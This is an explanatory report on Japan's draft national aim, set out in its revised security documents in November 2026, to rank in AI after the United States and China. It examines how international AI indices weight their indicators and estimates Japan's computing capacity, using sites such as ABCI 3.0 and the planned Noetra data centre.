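# Japan's standing in AI compared with the United States and China, November 2026

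## What Japan's draft says and what it builds on

In November 2026 the government of Japan drafted a new national aim of becoming the leading power in artificial intelligence (AI) after the United States and China. It intends to include the aim in the country's three national security documents, which it last adopted in December 2022 and has been revising through 2026. A country's standing in AI depends on, among other things, the computing capacity it hosts, the chips its firms make, the models its laboratories train, and the money, engineers and machines that put those models to use. The United States and China lead in most of these areas. Japan is one of several countries that could claim third place.

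### The November draft

The wire service Jiji Press (2026) reported the news in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*. On Wednesday, November 25, the government presented an outline of the economic security sections of the revised documents to a meeting of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and the party broadly approved it. The government aims to rank after the United States and China in AI. It also wants to reduce Japan's reliance on other countries' AI, arguing that diplomacy and defence will depend on economic and technological capabilities. It plans to invest intensively in automated driving and in physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the real world through robots, vehicles or machines. It also wants a technological advantage that would make Japan indispensable to other countries.

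*【1分解説】安保三文書とは？* (Ishizuki, 2025), written for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, explains how the three documents differ in rank and detail. The National Security Strategy, Japan's highest security policy document, sets principles and medium- and long-term goals. The National Defense Strategy sets out how to prepare and operate to meet those goals, and the Defense Buildup Program sets equipment, personnel and funding over five years. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced in October 2025 that work would begin on revising all three during 2026.

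The military parts of the revision also cover AI. Akahata's *安保３文書 概要判明* (2026) describes a government briefing to the LDP's defence division on November 11. Officials spoke of strongly promoting "intelligentised warfare" with AI and unmanned weapons, and they counted AI among six changes in Japan's security environment. Akahata is the Communist Party's newspaper and opposes the revision, which shows in its wording, but it gives a useful account of the timetable, reporting that the government was aiming for a decision in mid-December.

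The aim is still a draft. China News Service's *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026) cites Japanese reports that on December 1 the LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, were holding working-level talks on the documents. On December 5, Li's *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026) still described the revision as planned for within the year, so the Cabinet had not yet adopted the documents and the wording can still change. The disputes China News Service describes were over nuclear-powered submarines, exceptions to Japan's ban on nuclear weapons, and a five-year defence budget of nearly 60 trillion yen. None concerned AI, which is some reason to expect the AI passage to survive.

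### "Next after" or "third"

Coverage abroad quickly turned the aim into a specific rank. Utusan Malaysia's *Jepun sasar muncul kuasa besar AI global selepas AS dan China* (2026), for instance, described Japan as seeking third place behind the United States and China, while Jiji used only the word "after" and gave no rank.

The closest official Japanese wording is in the National Security Secretariat's *国家安全保障における「経済安全保障」の今後の方向性* (2026), a set of slides on the future direction of economic security. The Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the Cabinet, presented them on August 4, 2026, to a panel of experts advising on the revision. The slides use the phrase 米中に次ぐ立ち位置 (*Bei-Chū ni tsugu tachi-ichi*), "a position next after the United States and China". The verb *tsugu* is the ordinary one for coming directly below somebody in an order, so with two countries ahead the position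 is third, and the Malaysian paraphrase is fair. But *tachi-ichi* means a standing or position, which is looser than a numbered rank, and two or three other countries might claim the same standing. "Third place" is convenient shorthand, though the officials did not write the numeral.

The secretariat attached neither a year nor a measure to the aim, and Jiji reports neither for the November outline. This omission matters more than the choice between "next after" and "third". Without a measure, a minister could correctly say Japan had met the aim on one index while an opposition member correctly said it had failed on another.

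Most of the coverage dropped the first half of that sentence, in which the secretariat has Japan play "a major role" (主要な役割) in jointly creating a trustworthy AI ecosystem centred on the Indo-Pacific. The position after the United States and China follows from that role. The Chinese version, a Global Times news flash of November 26 carried in Sina Finance's *日本政府称要在AI领域确立“仅次于美国和中国的地位”* (2026), was stronger. It had Japan seeking a position "second only to" the two countries and a leading role (主导作用) in the region. Either the government hardened its language between August and November or the newspaper did so in translation, so the August wording is the safer guide.

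The regional ambition has a diplomatic programme behind it. In a memo attached to the Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of the panel's August meeting, panel member Kazuto Suzuki recalls that Takaichi updated Japan's "Free and Open Indo-Pacific" policy in May 2026 and made an economic foundation for the age of AI and data its first priority. The National Security Secretariat proposes to work with like-minded countries, including those of the Global South, on applications, AI models and data infrastructure. On this reading, Japan's standing would depend partly on its role as the hub of a group of countries that do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, and a comparison of its own machines and laboratories would capture only part of that standing.

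English reports use two other terms loosely. "Autonomy" translates 自律性 (*jiritsusei*) and means the ability to choose, run and keep running AI without depending excessively on any one country or company. "Indispensability" translates 不可欠性 (*fukaketsusei*) and means holding a technology or product that other countries cannot easily do without. The secretariat used both terms in August. "Sovereignty" is a different word, 主権 (*shuken*), which the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) combined with AI in its policy paper *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, dated May 19, 2026.

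By November the government was using all three ideas. The Taiwanese journalist Hung (2026) summarised a report on the draft by the Japanese newspaper Sankei in *借鑒烏克蘭 日本安保三文書修訂將強調基礎建設「韌性」*. According to that summary, the draft includes the pursuit of autonomy and indispensability, along with a concept of AI sovereignty, explained as using AI while avoiding too much reliance on other countries. The National Security Secretariat would also take charge of bringing AI into every part of government that deals with security.

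### From the most AI-friendly country to a rank among powers

In 2025 Japan's parliament passed the AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), which promotes the development and use of AI and provides for a national basic plan. While officials were preparing the first plan, Kyodo News' *Japan to promote domestic AI development for national security* (2025) reported that they wanted to avoid overdependence on foreign AI, develop more AI at home, and make Japan the friendliest country in the world to AI development and use. Kyodo called Japan a laggard in the field. The first AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on December 23, 2025, emphasized Japan's shrinking population, weak investment and stagnant wages.

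The vocabulary of the November draft took shape in April 2026, when a subcommittee of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party published *AI White Paper 2.0*, an English overview of its proposals. The subcommittee proposed to move from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty", rejecting what it called "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism", the belief that a country is safe only with AI it has built itself. Instead, it wanted strategic autonomy in core areas, a division of labour with friendly countries elsewhere, and to make Japan indispensable wherever its industry is already strong. It singled out automated driving as the field that would test AI Sovereignty most. It worried that because driving systems improve with the data they gather on the road, a late Japanese entrant would find the foreign systems further ahead each year. This helps explain why the November outline mentions cars by name.

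Much of the party's white paper appeared in government policy within three months, although it was not binding. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated July 14, the government commits to establishing open "AI Sovereignty", which consists of strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability, and to securing the autonomy of the whole system "from minerals to software". The plan focuses on physical AI and on vertical AI, which is built for one industry or field with that field's own data. The government also acknowledges that by 2025 the gaps between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened.

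The July plan contains the old aim, "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and the Cabinet Office says Japan will continue to pursue it. A different office introduced the position after the United States and China three weeks later, for a different purpose. The National Security Secretariat had been making the case since spring. Its *我が国を取り巻く安全保障環境の変化と「総合的な国力」の重要性* (2026), an April 27 paper on national power, described an age in which economic and technological strength determines diplomatic and defensive strength. In November, officials gave nearly the same reason for relying less on foreign AI.

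The new aim thus joined the old one. Being friendly to AI depends mostly on conditions at home. A government can improve its laws, buy AI for its ministries and train its staff whatever happens in other countries. Japan has started on this with an in-house system called GENAI for 180,000 government employees. But a country's rank also depends on how fast others progress. Japan could build more data centres and better models every year and still slip if South Korea or France moved faster.

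One member of the government's August panel called Japan one of the few countries besides the United States and China that could hold digital sovereignty across the entire range of AI technologies. The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes do not name the speaker and record no evidence for the claim. In slides for the same meeting, the National Security Secretariat described a more limited effort. It wrote that the United States and China seek autonomy and advantage in every layer of AI, while Japan's measures to become indispensable concentrate on applications, physical AI and vertical AI.

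### The layers of AI, from electricity to applications

Policy papers call these layers the "AI stack". Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. The model is the easiest layer to start with, because all the layers below it exist to produce and run it.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Computers set these numbers through training. They give the model text, images or other data with a piece missing, have it predict that piece, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A foundation model is a large model, trained this way on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one that is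 among the most capable available at the time.

Running a model after it has been trained is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the computer uses them to work out an answer, a piece of code or the next movement of a robot arm. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but serving users across a whole economy takes a great deal, so a country that trains no models itself may still need a lot of computing capacity.

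It also requires either the developer's permission or a copy of the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access, which it can withdraw by choice or on its government's orders. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. A Japanese hospital or factory that has done so can train the model further on its own records and keep using it if relations with the developer's country worsen, though it may never receive later versions.

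Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying huge tables of numbers. AI chips do far more of these multiplications at once than ordinary processors. They multiply so fast that fetching the numbers becomes the bottleneck, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the chip. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, along with the networks that let them work together on one task and the equipment that cools them. The resulting computing capacity is called compute. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. The LDP subcommittee therefore classes electricity, data centres and compute together as "core national infrastructure".

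The machines, silicon wafers and chemicals that chip factories need form another layer below the chips. The applications people use, from chatbots and coding tools to the software that steers a car, form the layer above the models.

No country leads in every part of AI. China generates the most electricity, while the United States has the most AI computing capacity. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and South Korean firms supply much of their memory. American firms have the strongest models and, in the National Security Secretariat's assessment, dominate the services that the general public uses. Among the open models that developers build on, American and Chinese ones are about level. Japan is strongest in chipmaking equipment, wafers and materials, though the Liberal Democratic Party noted that Japan's share of some kinds of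 equipment is falling.

The party concluded that because no nation dominates every layer, a country can make itself indispensable through the layers where it is good. That is true, but being indispensable in one layer does not make a country autonomous in another. Even if a Japanese firm supplies the wafer for an American chip made in Taiwan, a Japanese laboratory must still wait with other buyers to get that chip.

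## How countries are ranked in AI

The November draft names no measure, but several organisations already rank countries in AI. Most of their rankings are composite indices, which combine many statistics, called indicators, into one score for each country. The indices have different purposes. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine, including one on governments' readiness for AI, one on democratic values and one for Latin America alone. Only a few are meant to compare AI power as a whole.

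### From indicators to a score

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries and is a good index to learn from because its makers publish their formulas and weights. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues chose 42 indicators and grouped them into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure (*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024).

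Nobody can add dollars to patents or internet speeds, so the team first rescaled every indicator to run from 0 to 100:

rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The best country on an indicator gets 100 points and the worst gets 0. In 2023, for example, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, China scored only about 11.5 points despite ranking second.

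The team then took a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars:

V = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₈p₈) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₈)

V is the country's final score, each p is its score on one pillar, and each W is that pillar's weight. Four senior members of the Stanford team separately proposed weights between 0 and 10, and the tool uses the median of their proposals. Research and development has a weight of 10, economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 2 each, and diversity has 1.

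These weights reflect the available data as well as importance. The team considered education and responsible AI important but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries poorly. It also kept the weight for infrastructure at 6 because it had no figures on data centres. Multiplied together, the weights give four investment measures a combined share of about 12% of the final score, and the only chip indicator 4.6%.

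A pillar's influence also depends on how much countries' scores on it vary. The United States leads by so much in money and models that most other countries score near zero on those indicators, so less important indicators separate them. South Korea scored 20.48 overall for 2023, and by the tool's own weights, about 8.6 of those points came from having a national AI strategy, passing AI laws, mentioning AI in parliament, and posting about it on social media.

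### The newest editions

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), the latest Stanford edition, dates from November 2025. It extended the data through 2024 and used fewer indicators. According to the news site Aigazine, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, with Japan ninth at 16.04. Japan was 5.55 points behind India, which was 15.36 points behind China.

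In the previous edition, which used data for 2023, Japan also came ninth, with 18.47 points. The United States came first with 70.06, followed by China (40.17), the United Kingdom (27.21), India (25.54), the United Arab Emirates (22.72), France (22.54), South Korea (20.48) and Germany. Singapore was tenth with 18.15.

India rose from fourth to third, measured from the original edition's ranking for 2023, which had Britain third. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* has India seventh and Britain sixth for the same year, which would make India's rise four places. The most likely explanation is that Stanford recalculated the 2023 ranking with its revised indicators, in which case the change of method moved both countries down three places.

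The Global AI Index, published by the Observer and previously by Tortoise Media, ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators. Taiwan News lists its top ten as the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Japan is eleventh. Positions below the top few can change quickly in this index too. The Emirates ranked 20th in the 2024 edition, according to a table by the London institute Chatham House.

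The Swiss business school IMD published its World Digital and AI Ranking of 70 economies on November 11, 2026. ThaiPublica's *TMA เปิดผล “WDAIR 2026”* (2026) reports that the United States came first, followed by Singapore and the Netherlands, and that China came seventh. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026) reports that South Korea came tenth, and Xinhua's *Hong Kong ranks 4th in Asia in digital, AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that Hong Kong came eleventh overall and fourth in Asia. Singapore, China and South Korea are the three Asian economies above Hong Kong, so Japan must be twelfth or lower.

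IMD measures how well an economy can develop, adopt and govern digital technology and AI, and the technologically strongest countries tended to do worse on governance. These abilities are reasonable to measure, but they are quite different from power. IMD also rebuilt its method this year. Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026) reports that Switzerland fell from third place to ninth, but ThaiPublica explains that the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones.

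A Chinese state institute, working with Peking University, publishes an index that scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) gives 2025 scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China. The third country, which the article does not name, is 20.5 points behind China, with about two thirds of China's score. That gap is larger than the one between China and the United States.

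Other index designs produce stranger rankings. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece, ranks countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building rather than by their AI capability. China leads with 96.0, followed by South Korea (94.2), Sweden (92.5), Singapore (91.2), Finland (90.8), Germany (90.3), Japan (89.8), Taiwan (89.2), France and, in tenth place, the United States.

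| Index | United States | China | In third place | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 data | 1st | 2nd | United Kingdom | 9th |
| Stanford, 2024 data | 1st | 2nd | India | 9th |
| Observer | 1st | 2nd | Singapore | 11th |
| IMD, 2026 edition | 1st | 7th | Netherlands | 12th or lower |
| FNTV, 2026 edition | 10th | 1st | Sweden | 7th |

Japan ranks between seventh and eleventh in four of the five rankings and twelfth or lower in IMD's. Each ranking puts a different country third, so third place is much less settled than first or second.

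### What happens when the weights change

Fattorini and colleagues warn that countries in the middle of the Stanford ranking are so close together that slight changes in the weights can alter their order, and they let users set their own weights. In the 2023 results, for example, the standard weights give South Korea a score of 20.48, Japan 18.47 and Singapore 18.15.

Stanford's Innovation Index is a version of its overall AI ranking that counts only research and infrastructure, not investment. Fattorini and colleagues report Japan fourth on it with a score of 16.96, behind the United States, China and India and ahead of South Korea and Singapore. Japan scores lower on this index than it does overall, but most other countries' scores fall further.

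Now suppose that investment matters more. Singapore scored 21.85 on the economy pillar, about half of which is investment and most of the rest hiring and skills. Doubling that pillar's weight from 8 to 16 raises the sum of all the weights from 35 to 43 and gives Singapore

(35 × 18.15 + 8 × 21.85) ÷ 43 = 18.84

To stay ahead of Singapore, Japan would need about 20.5 on the same pillar. The Stanford team singled out Israel's 15.70 as a strong performance, so Japan probably falls short and ranks behind Singapore. The same data can therefore place Japan first among the three countries, or last or nearly last.

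Japan's ninth place for 2023 does not include any data on chips. The tool's only chip indicator had no data for any country that year, and in such cases the team drops the indicator and divides its weight among the others in its pillar. These results therefore cannot be recalculated with more weight on chips, a change that ought to help Japan.

Britain, in third place, was 8.74 points ahead of Japan. If a chip measure worth a tenth of the total score were added, Japan would need to beat Britain by 79 points out of 100 on it to draw level. If the measure were worth a fifth, a 35-point lead would be enough. Either lead is conceivable given Japan's position in wafers and equipment, but other chip producers would also gain from the change.

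### What the indices miss

In November 2026, Stanford's ranking still used data from 2024. *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), said the ranking tool would next be updated by the end of 2026. Scores can change a lot in two years. In the Chinese index, for example, Britain's score for venture capital in AI rose by nearly 35 points in a single year.

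Missing data also affects Japan's ranking. For 2023, the Stanford team had figures for 71% of the indicators for Japan, the lowest share of any country in the top ten, compared with 98% for Britain, France and Germany. The team replaced missing figures with the median of all countries, so Japan gets the median value on perhaps a quarter of the indicators, regardless of its actual performance. The education pillar also counts only degree programmes taught in English, so programmes taught in Japanese don't add to Japan's score, however many AI engineers they train.

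Countries rank differently by total than by per-head figures. In Stanford's 2023 ranking adjusted for population, Luxembourg led with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. For a security strategy the total is usually the better guide, since a large population doesn't make a rival's model less capable. But even Stanford's ordinary ranking mixes the two, adding the number of new AI companies, a total, to the share of workers with AI skills, a rate. As a result, Luxembourg scored 26.25 on economic competitiveness, within a point of China's 27.09.

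A country's rank also depends on how the ranking treats foreign-owned companies. Fattorini and colleagues explain Britain's high position partly by DeepMind, a leading laboratory in London that belongs to Google. Counting by location credits DeepMind's research to Britain, while counting by the parent company's headquarters credits it to the United States. Both methods are valid. Location is a fair guide to where the skilled people are, but a government worried about dependence on foreign companies needs to know who owns the laboratory and who can order it to stop selling.

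The gap in the index that most disadvantages Japan is its coverage of the chip supply chain. Stanford lacks chip data for some years, and when it has data, its indicator covers exports of diodes, transistors, light-sensitive devices and similar parts, so a country could score well by exporting solar cells. The definition does not mention AI processors or high-bandwidth memory, or the wafers, materials and equipment in which Japan is strongest. Such an index therefore understates how much the rest of the world depends on Japan, though a better one would not necessarily raise Japan to third.

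### Measuring one thing at a time

Countries can also be compared without weights, on a single hard measure such as the computing capacity they host or the ability of their best model. The web page for Stanford HAI's yearly survey, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists the top American model at 1,503 points and the top Chinese one at 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A 39-point gap means that voters would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time. China's score in the Vibrancy Tool, however, is less than half the American score. Both results can be right because the Vibrancy Tool measures activity across a whole economy, while the Arena scores here cover only each country's best model.

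Hard measures are easier to check, but each involves a choice about what to count. In a count of data centres, a small server building counts the same as a campus that draws as much power as a city. A count of models has the same weakness. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, reports that South Korea came third for notable models in Stanford's 2026 survey. That ranking is based on how many South Korean models experts thought worth recording, so it is little evidence of whether the best of them was the third best in the world.

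### What "after the United States and China" could mean

The phrase applies only to rankings in which the United States and China hold the top two places, in either order. It therefore doesn't fit IMD's ranking, where a country could come third and still be ahead of China, or FNTV's, where Japan is currently above the United States.

If the government means third place in a general index, the most natural choices are the Stanford and Observer rankings. On Stanford's latest scores, Japan would have to pass six countries and gain more than 5.55 points to reach third, assuming India's score did not change. This test is the easiest to announce. It is also the easiest to game, since passing AI laws and discussing AI in parliament both raise a country's Stanford score.

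Japan would pass a test of model capability if the best model outside the United States and China were Japanese. One excellent laboratory would be enough, even if the rest of the economy hardly used AI, and Japan could lose the position to a French or Korean laboratory's next release.

Rankings can count computing capacity in at least two ways, by where the machines are or by who owns them. An American company's data centre in Osaka counts for Japan by location and for the United States by ownership. Counting by location is more useful to a government that wants fast, plentiful AI for its firms, and counting by ownership to one that fears losing access.

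The aim could also refer to breadth, as the August panel member's remark about digital sovereignty suggested. Japan would then have to be reasonably strong in every layer, from materials to applications, while each rival lacked one or two, but it would not have to rank third in anything. This standard probably suits Japan better than any published index, but somebody would have to decide how strong each layer must be, and one very weak layer would invalidate the claim.

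The purpose of the documents is security, so the most demanding test is how much AI Japan could keep running if a foreign government or company cut off supplies. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) divides AI sovereignty into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent, and the test could be applied to each. A country could rank third in every index above and still do badly on this test if its best services ran on models that a foreign company could switch off.

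## Computing capacity and electricity

In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Japan probably holds around 1% of the world total, but there is little evidence for a precise figure.

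### Estimating Japan's share

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is of little use, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines this unit by the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. An H100 performs about 1.98 quadrillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse arithmetic common in AI work. The unit does not account for memory or the links between chips, which often limit inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore undervalue newer chips for running agents.

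In a study of chip smuggling, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Those proportions imply about 2 million H100-equivalents in China and 22 million worldwide, of which the American share would be about 16 million. Epoch's world figure in January 2026 was only "more than 15 million" (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), so these totals could well be off by a third.

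MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a Japanese bank's newsletter, lists 2.2 million ordinary servers installed in Japan, compared with 33.4 million in the United States, 21.2 million in China, 2.7 million in Britain and 2.5 million in Germany. India, France and Canada rank below Japan. If the 18% of AI chips outside the United States and China were divided among the other six countries in proportion to their servers, Japan would have 18% of those chips, or about 3% of the world total. That estimate is too high, because the list leaves out places with large AI data centres, such as Malaysia, South Korea and the Gulf states.

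Electricity gives a lower figure. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States by the end of 2026, more than 24 in China and about 31 in the other regions they track. The International Energy Agency estimated that Japan's data centres used about 19 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of just over 2 gigawatts. That is about 7% of the capacity outside the United States and China, which would give Japan 1.3% of the world's AI compute. Many Japanese data centres run banking and office software, while a larger share of the new capacity in Malaysia and the Gulf is for AI, so 1% seems a fair guess. A 1% share would have been about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 10% of China's stock and just over 1% of America's.

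In Epoch AI's dataset of AI clusters, the United States had about three quarters of the total performance in May 2025, China had 15%, and Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles. These shares are inconclusive because the dataset is incomplete. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues) estimated that it covered 10–20% of the world's total, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

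Epoch also compiles a newer database of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and smaller sites are hard to find. This is a particular problem for Japan, where many clusters occupy a few halls of a general data centre. Even for the sites it covers, Epoch expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

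### Who owns the machines and who can use them

Foreign companies own much of the AI compute in Japan. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta sell cloud services from data centres in Japan. Japanese customers can keep their data in the country, but the American companies decide what to install and whom to serve.

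In January 2024 Amazon pledged to invest 2.26 trillion yen (about $15 billion) in its Japanese cloud business by 2027. That April, Microsoft pledged to invest $2.9 billion in Japan over two years, and Oracle pledged more than $8 billion over ten. The three pledges total about $26 billion, part of which pays for ordinary servers rather than AI hardware. By comparison, Epoch AI's profile *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of SpaceX's AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at $35.8 billion.

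The clusters that Japanese organisations own are much smaller. The telecoms company SoftBank reported in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, including about 4,000 of the Blackwell generation, with a combined speed equal to about 14,000 H100s. SoftBank uses them to train its own language models and rents them out. In 2024, Sakura Internet, a cloud company from Osaka, planned to have about 10,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2027, with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) paying up to half the cost.

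The telecoms companies KDDI and SoftBank have taken over parts of a former Sharp television-panel factory in Sakai, near Osaka. KDDI opened its data centre there in January 2026. According to Converge Digest's *HPE and KDDI to Deploy Liquid-Cooled NVIDIA Blackwell AI Cluster* (2025), it uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that work as one machine. At the conversion rate Epoch uses for Colossus 2, each rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s, so KDDI would need more than thirty racks to match Japan's main public cluster. SoftBank bought a larger part of the factory and planned to open it in 2026 with about 150 megawatts of power. That could support far more chips than SoftBank has today, but the site will add to Japan's compute only when the chips arrive.

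The public cluster is ABCI 3.0, which belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute. AIST opened it in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the cluster amounts to 6,128 H100-equivalents. Companies and universities can apply for time on it, which makes it the most open of the large Japanese machines. METI also subsidises rented compute for model developers through its GENIAC programme. Some developers have spent that support on American clouds, whose machines can be in Japan but under an American company's control.

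The number of connected chips one developer can use at once matters most for training a large model. Colossus 2 has about 181 times the computing capacity of ABCI 3.0. If both ran at the same fraction of their peak speed, ABCI 3.0 would need about six months to do what Colossus 2 does in a day, and AIST would have to turn away all other users during that time.

Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer, adds little to the country's AI computing capacity. It was the fastest in the world from 2020 to 2022, but its designers built it for scientific simulation, with general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. Its peak speed at 8-bit precision equals that of only about 2,200 H100s. In the July plan, the Cabinet Office promises a new flagship system and more shared computing for researchers. RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, is developing the new system with Fujitsu and Nvidia for around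 2030. The target is 300 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, using roughly 40 megawatts. The system would have about 25 times the capacity of ABCI 3.0, but AI developers would share it with climate scientists, chemists and engineers.

### A worked example: the Noetra site

The largest AI site that Japan has announced as a national project belongs to Noetra, a company that SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded to build models for physical AI. Nvidia (2026) announced in July that it would supply 27,500 of its Rubin chips and 13,750 accompanying processors for the 140-megawatt site. Noetra plans to start building the site in April 2027 and operating it in June 2028.

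To convert the chips, divide the speed of a Rubin by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Nvidia rates a Rubin at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second:

27,500 × 17.5 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 243,000 H100-equivalents

Each Rubin thus counts for nearly nine H100s. The result is a peak figure, and real work runs well below peak on any chip.

The electricity figure is less certain, because "140 megawatts" could describe either the computing equipment or the whole site with its cooling. Epoch calls the computing equipment's draw IT power and, for most operators, multiplies it by 1.4 to get the whole facility's peak draw. The chips come in racks of 72, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory* gives the total as 382 racks. At roughly 200 kilowatts each, the racks would need about 76 megawatts, and storage and the wider network would add to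 that. This fits a site with about 100 megawatts of IT power and 140 in total. If the 140 were IT power alone, the whole site would draw nearly 200 megawatts, which seems too much for this number of chips.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 | – | January 2025 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 170 MW (IT) | August 2026 |
| Fugaku's successor, Japan | about 150,000 | about 40 MW | around 2030, planned |
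| Noetra, Japan | about 243,000 | 140 MW (probably total) | June 2028, planned |
| Colossus 1, United States | 276,000 | 340 MW (IT) | already running |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 946 MW (IT) | June 2026 |

Noetra's site would have about 22% of the capacity that Colossus 2 has now. SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 1,824,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027. Noetra's site would then have 13% of its capacity. Noetra's site, which is Japan's national project, would be a little smaller than the older SpaceX site described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already uses that site, among others, after agreeing in May 2026 to rent its whole capacity.

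Noetra compares much better with China's data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China by AI compute, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Noetra would have three times the Huawei campus's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will expand to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Noetra would still be 1.7 times as large. But Horinger is only one site, and China's estimated stock of AI compute at the end of 2025 was already equal to about eight Noetra sites.

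The comparison also shows how much Japan gains from buying Nvidia's best chips, which American export controls deny to China. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 about 1,180, and Noetra about 2,400 on the more likely reading of its power figure. Getting five times as much computing as Horinger from each megawatt is very valuable in Japan, which has few sites where data centres can connect to the grid. Japan keeps this advantage only while the United States allows the sales.

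### What the wait until 2028 costs

Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. June 2028 is 19 months after the November draft. If that growth rate holds, the world will by then be adding

2.5^(19/12) ≈ 4.3

times as much compute each quarter as in November 2026. Noetra's chips would therefore represent less than a quarter of the share of new capacity that they would represent today. To make up for the wait, Noetra would need about 118,000 Rubin chips instead of 27,500, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. That is nearly the size of Colossus 2 as it stands.

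A faster growth rate makes the loss larger. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson measured the whole stock of chips instead of new sales and found that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity grows 6.6-fold in 19 months. But Emberson's period includes the surge of 2023, so the lower rate is probably the better guide to the next two years.

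Some of the 19 months is outside Noetra's control, since Nvidia is only now increasing production of the Rubin and nobody could open such a site today. A better comparison is a private project in Narvik, Norway, where the cloud company Nscale will install more than 30,000 of the same chips for Microsoft in 2027, according to Converge Digest's *Nscale Expands Microsoft Deal with 30,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs*. If Nscale finishes in mid-2027, it will be about a year ahead of Noetra, and at current growth a year's delay cuts a site's share by 60%.

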